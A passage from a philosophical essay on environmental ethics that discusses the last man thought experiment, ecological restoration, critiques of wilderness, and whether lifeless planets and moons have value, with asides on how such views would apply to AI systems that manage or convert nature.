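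Attfield raises the practical difficulty that ecologists lack clear criteria for what counts as one ecosystem, let alone for its integrity. Elliot (2005), in *Instrumental Value in Nature as a Basis for the Intrinsic Value*, describes the logical objection that it is bizarre to treat a thing's usefulness in producing value as a reason to value it in itself. But Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation could be valuable for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. If he is right, a history of producing good things can matter. This doesn't show that ecosystems have produced more good than bad, since they also produce a great deal of suffering.

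### Value that people confer

Edwin Pister, a fishery biologist in California, spent years trying to save the Devil's Hole pupfish, which is about the size of a thumb and lives in desert pools. People kept asking him what good it was. At first he looked for uses, such as what doctors might learn from the kidneys of a fish that can live in water several times saltier than the sea. Eventually he found that asking "What good are you?" was a better answer than naming a use.

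Callicott uses the story to show that people already think they have more than instrumental value. Somebody who was useless to family, friends and employers would still expect to be allowed to live. But Callicott thinks "value" is a verb first. If nobody valued anything, nothing would be valuable, just as nothing would be desirable if nobody desired anything. So he doesn't conclude that a person or a fish would have this value in a universe without minds, as they would have mass.

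This account is compatible with valuing the pupfish for its own sake, because the value comes from people, who can confer it on something without benefiting from it. The account avoids Taylor's mysterious property, and it extends easily to species, ecosystems, the oceans and the atmosphere, because people can value these for what they are.

The last man is a hard case for the view that value depends on valuers. He is the only valuer left, he places no value on what he kills, and there will be no valuers after he dies. Lamb quotes Elliot's 1978 reply that a thing and the person who values it needn't exist at the same time. People who care today about what remains after the last man can give it value, even though they will be long dead. Lamb agrees that such a view has to allow value across time. Otherwise a last man who carefully protected the forests would have done no better than one who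 burnt them.

Callicott's view also has a problem with people who don't care about nature. He says that valuers don't value arbitrarily, and that environmental ethics gives them reasons to value nature, as abolitionists gave people reasons to oppose slavery. Suppose the last man hears those reasons and is unmoved. If they are good reasons whether or not anybody accepts them, then valuing nature looks more like recognizing its value than conferring it. If they are good reasons only when somebody accepts them, then he makes no mistake in rejecting them.

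### A fault in the man himself

In 1983 Thomas Hill shifted the question from the value of nature to the character of the person who destroys it. He describes a wealthy eccentric who buys a house with a beautiful garden, cuts down everything in it, including a huge old avocado tree, and covers the ground with asphalt. Hill suspects that such a person lacks proper humility, because he treats things as important only to the extent that they serve him. On this explanation, the last man can act badly even if plants have no rights or intrinsic value.

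Attfield reports an obvious reply, that something must make cutting the tree down reckless or vandalistic, and it is hard to see what could if the tree doesn't matter. The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment* makes a related complaint about Kantian versions, on which mistreating nature is wrong because it makes people worse. That is like saying bullying is wrong because it makes you a bad person, without mentioning the person you hurt.

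Altshuler, in *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, takes the virtue-based approach seriously but finds problems with the particular virtues that philosophers have proposed. In the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, virtues help their possessor to live well. Generosity usually does, but caring about distant rainforests may only give a city-dweller more to worry about. Gratitude to nature is also puzzling, because gratitude depends on the helper's intentions and a river has none. If John helps you move house and you then learn that he only wanted to get closer to your friend Jamie, you will probably feel less grateful.

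Altshuler proposes that people have direct obligations only to other human beings, and an indirect obligation to *experience* nature as placing obligations on them. The last man's fault would then lie in how he sees himself and the world rather than in failing a duty to the moss. Anyone who shares the Ethics Centre's complaint will think this account still leaves out the moss itself.

Bad character better explains why the last man's actions seem wrong than why the last people's do. His pointless destruction suggests a vice, but the last people's clearing of land to meet reasonable needs, or to keep frightened neighbours occupied, does not obviously suggest one. Someone who condemns both needs a reason to think that the forests themselves outweigh those needs.

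### Can anyone trust a judgment about the end of the world?

Everything so far depends on readers agreeing that the last man does wrong, and Altshuler says that plenty of his students don't. Those who do agree may still have future generations in mind, even though Routley's case stipulates that there are none. They may also be reacting to ugliness. Defacing Picasso's *Guernica* seems objectionable too, and an argument that put whales on a level with paintings would either protect far too much or protect whales far too little.

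Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, welcomed the comparison with art. He suggested in 1974 that if everyone were doomed to die next Christmas Day, somebody who cared about art would regret it more if great works perished at the same time. Don Mannison, another early critic, asked what anyone could say to people who feel no such regret. He argued that surveying people's answers would not show which answer is right. Philosophers have continued to criticize Routley's argument, including Sandin and Peterson in *The Last Man Argument Revisited* (2013).

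These are good reasons not to rely heavily on the last man case alone, but they also apply to the argument for converting the stars, which depends on people's judgements about populations of 10^38. Gottlieb discounts the intuition against the repugnant conclusion on similar grounds. Somebody who sets aside strange cases when they count against totalism should not rely on equally strange cases to support it.

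In *Intrinsic Value and the Last Last Man* (2017), the philosopher Zach Weber argues that the last man thought experiment is difficult to design. If the man is too much like us, his actions can't reveal value that is independent of humans, because human concerns are still part of the scene. If he is too far removed from anything human, words such as "good" and "wrong" no longer apply. The experiment needs a case between these extremes, which seems impossible to construct. Weber tries to construct one anyway with an "ultramodal" last man, using Routley's work in metaphysics and non-classical logic. Readers who wanted an argument about nature would then have to accept a lot of technical philosophy. Callicott can avoid this by accepting that human valuers are always part of the scene, but he then has to give up on proving that nature has value independently of all valuers.

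Sidgwick and the later Moore would raise a deeper objection, that only experience can be good. This is appealing because it is hard to say what would be good about a world in which nothing is good *for* anyone who could notice. But someone making the objection can confuse two claims, that nothing has value without somebody to value it and that only experiences are worth valuing. Callicott accepts the first and rejects the second. He adds that valuing isn't itself an experience, and gives the example of an unfaithful husband who doesn't realize that he loves his wife until she leaves him.

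The second claim remains a moral view in its own right, and neither Callicott nor Routley disproves it. A person who finds nothing to regret in the destruction of Flora can hold it consistently, but they must also find nothing to regret in what the last man does if he kills only plants.

### The cost of denying it

Many people who love wild places are reluctant to call them intrinsically valuable, partly because such value sounds mysterious. They may also see no need to. Bryan Norton's convergence hypothesis holds that caring about humans and caring about nature for its own sake lead to the same policies, provided we take a broad and long-term enough view of human interests. Forests, for example, supply clean water, medicines, beauty and inspiration to people now and in the future.

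Samuelsson (2022) argues in *The Cost of Denying Intrinsic Value in Nature* that people who care about nature cannot consistently defend the claim that we ought to protect certain species and places unless they accept that nature has intrinsic value in some sense. *A Counterfactual Argument for Environmentalists to Endorse Non-Instrumental Value in Nature* (2021) makes the related argument that relying on nature's usefulness is risky even if something like Norton's hypothesis is true.

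The pupfish illustrates the risk. Callicott says that its extinction would leave the biosphere poorer but working just as well. He draws on the biologist David Ehrenfeld's point that the rarest species are both the most likely to disappear and the least likely to matter to the rest of an ecosystem. An advanced technology that could purify water, design medicines and hold back floods would also remove many of the practical reasons to keep a forest. Concern for nature's usefulness and concern for nature itself could then lead to different decisions, just when people had the most power to convert forests.

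Callicott thinks usefulness would be the wrong reason to protect nature even if nature always stayed useful. In his comparison, Lincoln could have told slave owners that hired workers were cheaper because employers can lay them off in slack seasons. If the owners had freed their slaves for that reason, they would have done the right thing without understanding why slavery was wrong. The comparison assumes that people can wrong nature, which anthropocentrists deny.

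Samuelsson's argument concerns what else people who already care about nature should accept, so it gives no reason to care to somebody who doesn't. It also doesn't require the strongest kind of intrinsic value. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, doubts that biodiversity has moral standing or a value wholly independent of valuers, but finds it plausible that it has intrinsic value in a weaker sense that leaves both questions open. Others still resist, as in a short reply to Samuelsson titled *A Possibility for Environmentalists to Deny Intrinsic Value in Nature* (2024).

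### An artificial agent in the last man's place

An AI could end up in the last man's position without any catastrophe. The Routleys mention travellers who reach a new planet and destroy its ecosystems, and a machine could do the same around a star no person will ever visit. A rule against harming people would not restrain it there. OpenAI's 2025 goal of preventing serious harm to "users or others" has the same gap as the freedom principle, unless "others" includes more than people. If the last man does wrong, such a rule is incomplete, and what designers should add depends on why his act is wrong.

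If Taylor is right, every organism counts morally, including microbes, so an AI would need further rules to justify the use of disinfectant. On Rolston's view, the AI should protect working ecosystems. Storing each species' DNA or keeping a few of each in greenhouses would then fail to preserve most of what matters. But the AI's designers would have to specify where one ecosystem ends and another begins.

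Either view would also shift the burden of proof, a point Callicott borrows from Warwick Fox. If a thing has intrinsic value, anyone who wants to harm it must justify doing so beforehand. The harm can still be allowed, just as states imprison people and send soldiers to war. At present a timber company can fell an old forest unless somebody goes to court to stop it. If the law recognized the forest's intrinsic value, the company would have to go to court for permission. If a machine could clear land faster than anyone could object, the outcome might depend on who has the burden of proof.

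Callicott's theory raises the question of who counts as a valuer. Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, consider whether AI systems might one day count, and observe that artificial valuers could outvote everybody else because manufacturers could mass-produce or copy them. Callicott can't easily exclude them for lacking consciousness, because he finds it plausible that plants value themselves without it. But if being valued were enough to make something intrinsically valuable, a company could make car parks intrinsically valuable by building a billion machines that valued them. To avoid this, he would have to rely on his claim that valuing needs good reasons, and those reasons would have to apply to the machines' designers as well.

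It is least clear how a character-based account would apply to a machine. Kant held that cruelty to animals is wrong because it damages the way people treat one another. His reason carries over to an AI only if learning to flatten forests without hesitation also makes the system more careless with people, which is a factual question about training. Hill's version applies only to agents that can have or lack humility. Designers could give a machine steady habits of restraint and call them its character, but they would still have to explain why those habits are good. Aristotle's answer was that virtues are part of living well, but a machine may have no life that can go well or badly. Altshuler's account draws on features of human beings, so it doesn't directly apply to anything else.

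Hill's question does apply to the builders. What sort of people would make a machine that strips a living planet because nobody told it not to? That gives them a reason to restrain it while they still can. But if the machine stripped a second living planet long after their deaths, it would be hard to say, on a purely character-based view, what further wrong anyone had done.

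## Does it matter that a place is untouched, or only what it contains?

Suppose a builder offers to clear a wild valley painlessly and rebuild it with more species and a more beautiful river. Somebody who values the valley for its own sake might accept, since the new one would have more of what they love about the old one. Or they might feel that the offer overlooks part of what they value. An advanced AI could one day make such an offer and carry it out. Whether to accept depends on whether a place is valuable only for what it contains or also for how it came to be.

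### Forged paintings and planted trees

The philosopher Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982) considers a mining company that wants to dig up some dunes for rutile, a mineral in beach sand, and promises to restore them afterwards. Everyone agrees that the dunes have value apart from their usefulness, but the company says the loss will be temporary. Its argument relies on what Elliot calls the "restoration thesis", the claim that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying the original. Mining on Fraser Island in Australia had already raised this issue. Elliot thought real restorations usually went badly, but for the sake of argument he imagines one so good that close inspection reveals no trace of the mining.

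An engineer might say that two landscapes alike in every detail must be equally valuable. Elliot replies that this assumes what the engineer needs to prove, that only present qualities count. People often care about origins too. Someone given what they think is a Vermeer will be disappointed to learn that it is an exact replica of a lost one. Someone who treasures a delicate carving will feel differently about it on learning that its maker killed a person for the bone. In both cases the object itself has not changed. Elliot thinks a wild landscape likewise has a continuity with the past that clearing breaks and no copy can restore.

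Even if a natural history adds to a place's value, an improved replacement can be worth more. The engineer thinks a place's value depends only on its present qualities, so a place with better qualities is a better place. Elliot thinks value also depends on history, and that a natural history adds to it. On his view a perfect copy is worth less than the original, but the builder is offering a place with more species and a finer river. If those improvements add 20 points of value and the lost history was worth 10, the trade is still a good one.

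Elliot accepts this. He calls his argument an extra reason for preservation, but not a decisive one. He also denies that natural things are always good, since disease is natural, and he allows that people might improve a barren landscape by making it richer. He doesn't say how much a natural history is worth, which anyone considering the builder's offer would need to know.

Elliot's comparison with art supports less than he wants. The carving is spoiled by a killing, which has nothing to do with whether the object is natural. The Vermeer is precious partly because of what Vermeer achieved, and the valley is not anyone's achievement. Elliot considers a version of this objection and replies that people judge forests with knowledge as well as feeling. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash, but he valued it less once he learned that people had planted it after a fire. But an expert could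 have worked this out from the trees' uniform size and spacing, so part of the difference was in the trees themselves. A perfect copy would give no such clue.

Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the forgery analogy and thinks Elliot's paper is better read as a reason to separate two kinds of restoration. A malicious restoration is an excuse for doing damage, whereas a benevolent one repairs harm that has already happened. The builder's offer is malicious by this test, because the builder uses the promise of a new valley to justify clearing the old one. That is a good reason to distrust the builder, but it doesn't settle whether the new valley would be worse.

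The engineer's view looks better if we imagine a glacier scouring out the same valley and a richer set of species moving in after it melts. Few people would say those species were worth less because of how they got there. If a builder produces the same result, Elliot has to explain why it matters that a person caused it.

### Made for a purpose

The philosopher Eric Katz argues in *Artefacts and Functions* (1993) that an artefact exists only because somebody wanted it for something, while natural things have no purpose. Nobody designed the mountain lion to keep down the number of deer, for example. On this view, a forest that people redesign becomes an artefact, even if their only aim was to copy nature and the trees grow just as they would have anyway. Katz therefore calls it a "big lie" to describe such a project as restoring nature, a phrase he repeats in *Ecological Restoration and Domination*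 (2015).

Elliot objects that something valuable is lost. Katz adds that people wrong nature. He starts from Kant's principle that people must treat one another as ends and never merely as means, and extends it to whatever develops independently of human design, including rivers and rocks. On this view, controlling such a thing dominates it, so improving the valley would wrong it even if every change were for the better. But Kant's principle was meant for people, who have aims that others can frustrate. Katz himself insists that a river has no aims, so it is hard to see what domination takes away from it.

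Most of Katz's critics have objected to his use of the word "artefact". Yeuk-Sze Lo points out that a baby conceived by in vitro fertilization isn't an artefact, and neither is a woman with a pacemaker. She adds that people may restore bamboo for the pandas' sake rather than their own. Katz answers that the pacemaker does make the woman slightly more of an artefact, and that people really plant the bamboo because they like to watch pandas. The second answer is weak. Parents like to see their children happy, but it doesn't follow that they feed their children for their own entertainment.

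Steven Vogel, another critic, compares restoration to having a child, which people do on purpose to create somebody who will go their own way. Katz replies that restorers usually have a very specific ecosystem in mind, so they are more like parents who have decided their baby will be a concert pianist. That seems fair to somebody recreating the American prairie as it was before European settlers arrived, but less fair to somebody who removes a dam and then leaves the river alone.

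Richard Sylvan, who devised the last man thought experiment under his earlier name, Routley, held that nature can eventually erase human influence. If a gardener stops weeding, the forest comes back. Katz concedes that the new forest may not be an artefact, but says it will never be the forest that would have grown if nobody had made a garden there.

King (2019), in *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration*, defends restoration as a collaboration with other species. Katz himself doesn't want people to leave their damage as it is. He thought Exxon should clean up the Alaskan coast after its oil spill, to make the best of a bad situation. A teaching outline of Katz's essay *The Big Lie* questions whether his view allows this. If restoring a place makes it more of an artefact, he can recommend the clean-up for people's sake but apparently not for nature's.

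### Whose wilderness?

Elliot's and Katz's arguments both depend on some places having a natural history. In *The Trouble with Wilderness*, Cronon (1995) argues that wilderness is largely a human invention. In the eighteenth century, English speakers used the word for land that was savage, desolate or barren, and its nearest synonym was "waste", Locke's word for the American woods. By the late nineteenth century, Americans were comparing the same kind of land to Eden. Cronon traces the change to the Romantic idea that people could glimpse God on mountaintops and in waterfalls, and to nostalgia for the frontier. The choice of national parks reflected this taste. Americans protected canyons and peaks first, didn't make a swamp a national park until the 1940s, and still had no national park in the grasslands when Cronon wrote.

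The emptiness of these places was also partly artificial. The government set up many parks soon after it had fought its last wars against Native Americans and moved them onto reservations. Tourists could then imagine they were seeing the country as it had always been. The Blackfeet gave up land that became part of Glacier National Park on condition that they could keep hunting there, but officials have since accused them of poaching.

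The Indian historian Ramachandra Guha had made a related charge in a 1989 essay on what he called radical American environmentalism. He argued that applying the American idea of wilderness to India, a long-settled and densely populated country, took resources from the poor and gave them to the rich. His main example was India's tiger reserves, from which the authorities displaced villagers while wealthy tourists came to visit. He also thought conservationists neglected the problems that mattered most to poor people, such as shortages of fuel, fodder and water.

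Land that looked empty often had a long human past. Cronon notes that people have altered their surroundings for as long as there are records, and that people have lived in many tropical forests for millennia. Erle Ellis and colleagues estimated in 2021 that people already lived on nearly three quarters of Earth's land 12,000 years ago, and shaped it by hunting, burning and spreading useful plants.

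None of this shows that wild places lack value. People can come to value something for odd historical reasons and still be right to value it, and Cronon himself says that large tracts of nature deserve protection. The evidence is a bigger problem for Elliot's argument, which depends on the history being true. Elliot imagines John, a nature lover who walks happily through a restored forest he believes is ancient, and says that John gets less than he thinks. Elliot also praises John Muir for valuing the Hetch Hetchy Valley in California as a place no human hand had shaped. If Native Americans had been burning and gathering there for centuries, Muir was in much the same position as the nature lover by Elliot's standard.

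In the Wilderness Act of 1964, the US Congress defined wilderness as land "untrammeled by man", where man is "a visitor who does not remain". A trammel is a restraint, so land can be untrammelled even if people once changed it, as long as nobody controls it now. The phrase about visitors is more troubling, because it leaves no room for people who live there. The Act also says that officials should protect and manage such land to preserve its natural conditions, so Congress evidently thought that land could be managed to some extent and still be untrammelled.

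### More natural and less natural

Both Elliot and Katz say that naturalness comes in degrees. In *The Call of the Wild*, Katz (1992) holds that nature has value to the extent that it avoids modification by human technology. He gives the example of wolves returning to the American West. They might walk in from Canada, or people might move wild Canadian wolves there, breed them in captivity before releasing them, release the offspring of zoo animals, or clone them. Each method could produce an equally healthy population, but Katz thinks the population's value depends on how much people intervened.

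Treating naturalness as a matter of degree answers the complaint that nothing natural is left. A forest where people occasionally lit fires is still far more natural than a timber plantation. But a restored forest can also be highly natural, as the teaching outline points out, so calling it a lie seems like an exaggeration.

A single scale also hides the difference between how much people have changed a place and how much they control it now. People greatly changed farmland that was abandoned 300 years ago, but nobody controls it today. They have changed a never-logged forest less, but they control it more if rangers put out every fire there. Anyone who wants to preserve wildness has to decide whether past change or present control matters more, and judging places by whether they are "untouched" gives more weight to past change.

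### Respect for what nobody made

In *On green* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith approaches the same question through a feeling. Green is the colour of nature in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, and he uses it to name an attitude that he thinks people who worry about AI tend to overlook. He imagines somebody casually cutting down a giant, ancient redwood for lumber. This seems wrong to him, and the closest he gets to explaining why is that the tree is owed a kind of respect, though he wishes he had a clearer account. He isn't thinking about undiscovered vaccines, other people's enjoyment or the animals that depend on the tree, and he doesn't suppose that the tree is conscious.

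Carlsmith is more definite about joy. People enjoy things they didn't make and don't control, such as a friend's conversation, a wave they are surfing or a mountain range. Some of this joy could disappear if technology let people choose everything about their surroundings. He admires a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea* who could keep off the rain by magic but lets it fall. Katz thinks working in a garden teaches people to dominate nature, but Carlsmith likes gardens because the gardener does part of the work and the plants do the rest.

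Many readers with a scientific outlook will answer that nature is cruel, or at best indifferent, and doesn't deserve deference. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously. He quotes a story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the supposed villain dismisses the balance of nature as an excuse that comfortable wizards use for not helping the poor. He describes ants that raid other colonies and raise the stolen young as labourers. He also thinks nature can't guide people's choices, because everything they do, including making styrofoam, is part of nature too.

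This objection seems right, and it defeats the idea that people should do as nature does. It is less effective against Carlsmith's example, because somebody can leave a redwood standing without taking moral lessons from ants. But it does show that respect for a place can't be unconditional, since leaving the place alone also means leaving alone whatever is bad in it.

Carlsmith also discusses G. A. Cohen's conservatism, which applies to the builder's offer. Cohen taught at All Souls College in Oxford, and thought that because the college already existed and was valuable, people had some reason not to replace it with a better one. This reason doesn't depend on whether anyone designed the thing, so it protects an old college as well as an old valley. It would also protect the builder's valley once that existed. Carlsmith gives this reason limited weight. He thinks people often should replace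 something if the replacement is still better after counting the downsides of the change and everyone's attachment to the original. He says the important question is how much weight Cohen's reason deserves, which Cohen declined to answer.

### A forest in an AI's care

Suppose the town keeps the old forest on the slope and puts an AI system in charge of it. Cameras and microphones cover every hectare. The system turns loggers away, puts out fires, treats diseased trees, replants gaps after storms and moves patches of the rare moss to where they will grow best. Two centuries later the forest is in excellent condition, and no visitor can tell that anybody has looked after it. Is it still wild?

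The question hardly matters to the engineer, who counts only present qualities. The forest has everything it had before and is healthier. But the engineer has no reason to stop at repairs. If a different mix of trees would be richer, then by the engineer's standard the system should plant it. After enough small improvements, the town would have the builder's valley without having agreed to it.

Elliot considers an objection to a similar case, that wilderness which survives only because people put a boundary around it is already an artefact. He answers that protecting a place differs from making it, and that preventing damage differs from repairing it afterwards. So the forest stays wild if the system turns away loggers, but becomes less wild if the system replants trees. Elliot also wants to allow protection against natural threats, such as starfish that damage the Great Barrier Reef. But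 fires started by lightning are part of a forest's own history, and putting them all out would change what grows there for centuries. Elliot's reasoning would be more consistent if the system kept out only the threats that people cause.

Small repairs also add up. Say that in each decade the system replants or treats a random 5% of the forest. After a century, 0.95^10 or about 60% of it has never had any treatment, and after five centuries only 8%. At half a percent per decade, 78% would still be untreated after five centuries. A system could sincerely aim to preserve a wild forest and end up with one that it had almost entirely rebuilt, without any single repair that looked like the turning point. (Sylvan would add that treated patches can become wild again if the system then leaves them alone.)

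Katz would say that the town has a garden. In *Geoengineering, Restoration, and the Construction of Nature* (2015), he uses "a garden, or a zoo" to describe a world that people must continually manage to meet their goals. Hettinger, in *Nature Restoration as a Paradigm for the Human Relationship with Nature*, describes a similar worry about managers who decide when nature will burn and which plants and animals to allow. The AI would make such decisions every day. Saying that no human is involved wouldn't do much to answer the worry, since the AI is carrying out the town's plan.

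Katz defines domination as altering natural processes, so a system that watches everything but never acts inside the boundary seems not to dominate the forest. Some people will find this too lenient, since each tree would be standing because the system had let it stand, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. The town could meet this worry by giving the system tools for acting only at the forest's edge. Carlsmith's wizard suggests a more relaxed view, on which the power to stop the rain is no problem so long as the wizard lets it fall.

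Constant watching matters more if wildness lies, as Vogel thinks, in events that nobody can predict or control. Planting a few trees needn't end this kind of wildness, because nobody knows exactly how they will grow. But a system that could forecast every falling branch and prevent the unwanted ones would leave very little of it. The Wilderness Act raises another difficulty. It was written with human visitors in mind, and they go home, whereas the AI never leaves. The Act also generally bans installations beyond the minimum that managers need, so the town would have to justify its cameras.

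Cronon and Guha give reasons to examine the boundary itself. Some of the people the system turns away may have gathered firewood on the slope all their lives. The system might catch all of them, while rangers miss most. A town that wants to guard a reserve this strictly should first find out who already uses the land and agree with them on what they may keep doing.

The hardest order to write covers what the system should do if a native fungus is about to kill the last of the moss. The engineer would save the moss, and so would Cohen, because it exists and is valuable. Someone who cares about the forest's independence has a reason to let the fungus spread, even though the forest would lose a species. Carlsmith notices the same tension in the effort to save the northern white rhino, which takes a great deal of human control. An order to keep the forest wild wouldn't settle what the system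 should do, so the town would have to decide whether it is protecting the moss or the process that produced it.

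## Is there a reason to leave lifeless planets and moons alone?

As far as anyone knows, Mars has nothing that feels, grows or could be worse off, which makes it the hardest kind of place to defend for its own sake. Even ecocentrism doesn't obviously help. In *On the Moral Permissibility of Terraforming*, Schwartz (2012) points out that Leopold's ecocentric principle protects only living communities, and a sterile planet has none.

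Philosophers have mostly debated this question in terms of terraforming, which means altering a whole planet until life from Earth can survive in the open there. Schwartz describes one way to terraform Mars. People would spread dust over the polar ice so that it absorbed more sunlight. Frozen carbon dioxide would turn to gas and trap heat, which would release more carbon dioxide. They would then crash icy asteroids into the planet to supply water, add engineered bacteria to make oxygen, and perhaps fetch nitrogen from Titan, a moon of Saturn. Terraforming Mars could therefore use up parts of several other worlds. Even optimistic estimates put terraforming centuries away, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Thorny Ethics of Planetary Engineering*.

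### Value without life

The best-known attempt to find value in lifeless planets and moons is Rolston's (1986) *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*. Rolston first argues that stars are at least instrumentally valuable, because life depends on them. They made the carbon and iron in living bodies, and on the physics he cites, a universe with only a galaxy's worth of stars would have expanded and collapsed again in about a year. But he thinks it would be short-sighted to stop at instrumental value. Matter and energy keep forming distinct things, such as canyons, crystals, storms and rings, and he holds that this productive power is the root of all value. He thinks these things have value of their own wherever they have "formed integrity", which roughly means that each stands out from its surroundings as a whole with its own shape and history. He compares the early stages of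 the universe to the opening movements of a symphony, which prepare for the finale but are also worth having for themselves.

Rolston admits that canyons have no interests and that nothing in them can be hurt or disappointed. His argument is weakest where he infers that because a process can produce value, everything it produces has value. Somebody might value the process only because it led to living minds, and would then see little value in a planet where it produced only gravel. Rolston needs the further judgement that a canyon is valuable in its own right. The comparison with a symphony doesn't support that judgement, because a symphony has listeners. He replies that people who admire a canyon are responding to creative activity that was there long before them. Both sides can agree that the canyon existed before its admirers and still disagree about whether it was already good.

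He is more persuasive when he warns against treating uninhabitable planets as failures. Nobody condemns a rock for failing to be a tree. People have learned to value Antarctica, the Sahara and the deep sea, where they can't live comfortably, and Rolston sees no reason to judge Mars by whether it suits them. He also has a warning about his own project. Choosing nature reserves on other worlds today may be more foolish than it would have been for Columbus to plan national parks. But he thinks Americans would have inherited a better continent if somebody had worried about preserving it before the nineteenth century, so he offers six preliminary rules:

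1. Respect any natural place that deserves a proper name for what it is. Rolston imagines military commanders testing whether their bombs could destroy Phobos, a moon of Mars, or Jupiter's Great Red Spot. He says they shouldn't do so without an overriding reason.
2. Respect exotic extremes, such as the ice volcanoes and seas of liquid methane that he thought might exist on Titan. (The Cassini spacecraft later found the seas.)
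3. Respect places of historical value. Jupiter's moon Callisto preserves the scars of a bombardment four billion years ago. On Earth's Moon, Rolston might let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on the plain called Mare Imbrium, but not in the crater Tycho, which he considers historically more interesting.
4. Respect places of active and potential creativity. Io, another of Jupiter's moons, erupts constantly and has a surface "as young as yesterday".
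5. Respect places of aesthetic value. He names no world under this rule, but earlier he says that anyone who enjoys cliffs and gorges will delight in Valles Marineris, a Martian canyon system as long as the United States is wide.
6. Respect places of transformative value, which change how people see everything else. In space, "day", "year" and "up" lose their usual meanings. Rolston hopes this will shake people out of their narrowness, as the Scientific Revolution did in Europe.

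These rules protect a great deal, partly because places can qualify for opposite reasons. Callisto qualifies because its surface has barely changed for four billion years, and Io because its surface is constantly changing. Rolston notices this tension. But a place that meets one of the rules only enters the "calculus of tradeoffs", and he doesn't say how much it counts there.

Schwartz argues that some of the rules could even favour terraforming. If Mars has the potential to support ecosystems, then giving it some would develop its potential creativity. The value of Mars's history doesn't clearly count against terraforming either. If explorers discovered that an extinct alien race had once terraformed Mars, that would surely make the planet's history more interesting, so it is hard to see why human terraforming would only subtract from it. Schwartz concedes that terraforming could destroy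 evidence of earlier events, though it would probably leave most of the deeper geological record intact.

### What's in a name?

Schwartz objects to the rule about proper names because people name things far too freely. Students at Michigan State University, for example, call their section of the basketball arena the "Izzone", and many near-Earth asteroids have names too. The rule's apparent advantage is that it is the easiest to apply, since anybody can check a map.

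Rolston had already excluded names that people give for convenience or for historical reasons, such as the Hellas Basin on Mars and Halley's Comet. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a place has earned its name, and after that judgement the name adds nothing. People who care about Mars can disagree about whether a place qualifies. Michael Lindquist, in *An Exploration of Environmental Values in Outer Space*, lists the Hellas crater among the places that give Mars its unique character, while Rolston treats its name as a mapmaker's label.

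Names also depend on who has observed a place. Valles Marineris is named after Mariner 9, the spacecraft that photographed it in the early 1970s. The canyons were just as deep before anyone knew about them. Protecting places for their cultural fame would be even less impartial. The philosopher Tony Milligan observes in *Valuing Humans and Valuing Places* (2018) that Rheasilvia, a peak on the asteroid Vesta, is slightly taller than the Martian volcano Olympus Mons. Dante wrote about Mars but not about Vesta, so an appeal to cultural heritage would protect the volcano and might miss the taller peak.

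Rolston says only that a deserved name *signals* that people have perceived integrity in a place. That is reasonable, but the lack of a name may mean only that nobody has visited. Almost no planet around another star has named features, so the rule gives the least guidance about the places with the most to convert. An AI could quickly survey such a planet and name its features, but this would not make them more valuable.

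### Could anyone owe something to a planet?

Lindquist tries to do without names. He builds on the philosopher Keekok Lee, who argued in the 1990s that Mars deserves awe and humility partly because humans depend on its gravity, which helps keep Earth in its present orbit, while Mars doesn't depend on humans. Schwartz answers that any object of the right mass in the right place would have the same effect, whatever its surface was like. Lindquist drops the claim about dependence and proposes that a thing has moral status if no purpose imposed from outside governs its existence and nothing could replace it.

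The word "governs" matters because Lindquist wants to include animals that people have bred or engineered. A cow whose genes make her produce a useful protein exists partly for that purpose, but she still has a life of her own. Lindquist also explains what he means by irreplaceable. A pencil can replace a pen if somebody only wants to write a letter, but a gift shop poster can't replace Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Similarly, people who have lost a dog are hurt when somebody tells them to get another one.

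Lindquist thinks Mars meets both conditions, and he concludes that terraforming it would be wrong without a strong enough reason. Economic gain would not be enough, but avoiding imminent extinction might be. However, he says Mars is irreplaceable because it has aesthetic and historical value in itself, and he assumes this value more than he argues for it. Someone who thinks lifeless rock has no such value can accept both conditions and deny that Mars meets them. It is also unclear why the lack of a purpose should matter so much. Lindquist treats the duty not to destroy a painting as aesthetic and the duty to Mars as moral, but the fact that nobody made Mars doesn't obviously make the duty to it moral.

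Persson (2019), in *Ethics for an Uninhabited Planet*, argues that nobody can owe anything to a lifeless planet, because moral standing requires a point of view from which things can go better or worse. A piece of granite has no point of view on whether it stays where it is or becomes a statue, so any duty about the granite must be a duty to somebody else. The philosopher Alan Marshall had argued that the moral circle has already widened from the men of one's own community to women, foreigners and animals, and could naturally expand to include plants, microbes and rocks. Persson replies that each past extension had its own good reasons, and that including rocks would require good reasons too.

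A defender of Mars could say instead that the planet has objective value, meaning value that doesn't depend on anyone's valuing it. Persson's objection is that nobody can tell which things have it. Rolston's evidence is that lifeless landscapes have grace, symmetry and harmony, but those are qualities that appeal to humans, so they can't show that a canyon would be good if it appealed to nobody. Persson borrows an example from Monty Python to make the point. If putting things on top of other things turned out to have objective value, he still wouldn't think anyone had a duty to do it. (Rolston could fairly complain that a silly example makes this too easy.)

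Persson does accept that people can value Mars as an end, even if they never use it or go there. Many would protest if a company strip-mined Mount Everest. A lack of neighbours seems an odd reason to deny protection to Olympus Mons, a far taller mountain on Mars, and Persson points out that people on Earth know about it and can care about it from here. Their caring gives others a reason to take the mountain into account, but it doesn't settle the matter, since other people care just as sincerely about bringing Mars to life.

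### Reasons that can be outweighed

Milligan reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He sets aside whether value exists independently of valuers and starts from the fact that people value some places for more than their usefulness. An ageing ecologist, for instance, may defend a wilderness he will never enter again. Milligan suggests that such people value a place's integrity as a whole, which needn't mean its appearance. For example, nobody would let a souvenir company hollow out the Sphinx, even if the outside looked the same.

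This matters for mining, which is likely to reach other worlds long before terraforming does. Milligan (2013), in *Scratching the Surface*, considers helium-3, a light form of helium that might one day fuel fusion reactors. The Moon's soil holds about four parts per billion, so a company would have to process 250,000 tonnes of soil for each kilogram. Milligan estimates that it would take about 40 tonnes of helium-3 a year to match what nuclear fission contributes to the world's energy. Miners digging three metres deep would strip a square about 40 kilometres on each side every year. After fifty years they would have dug up an area the size of Austria, about 0.2% of the Moon's surface.

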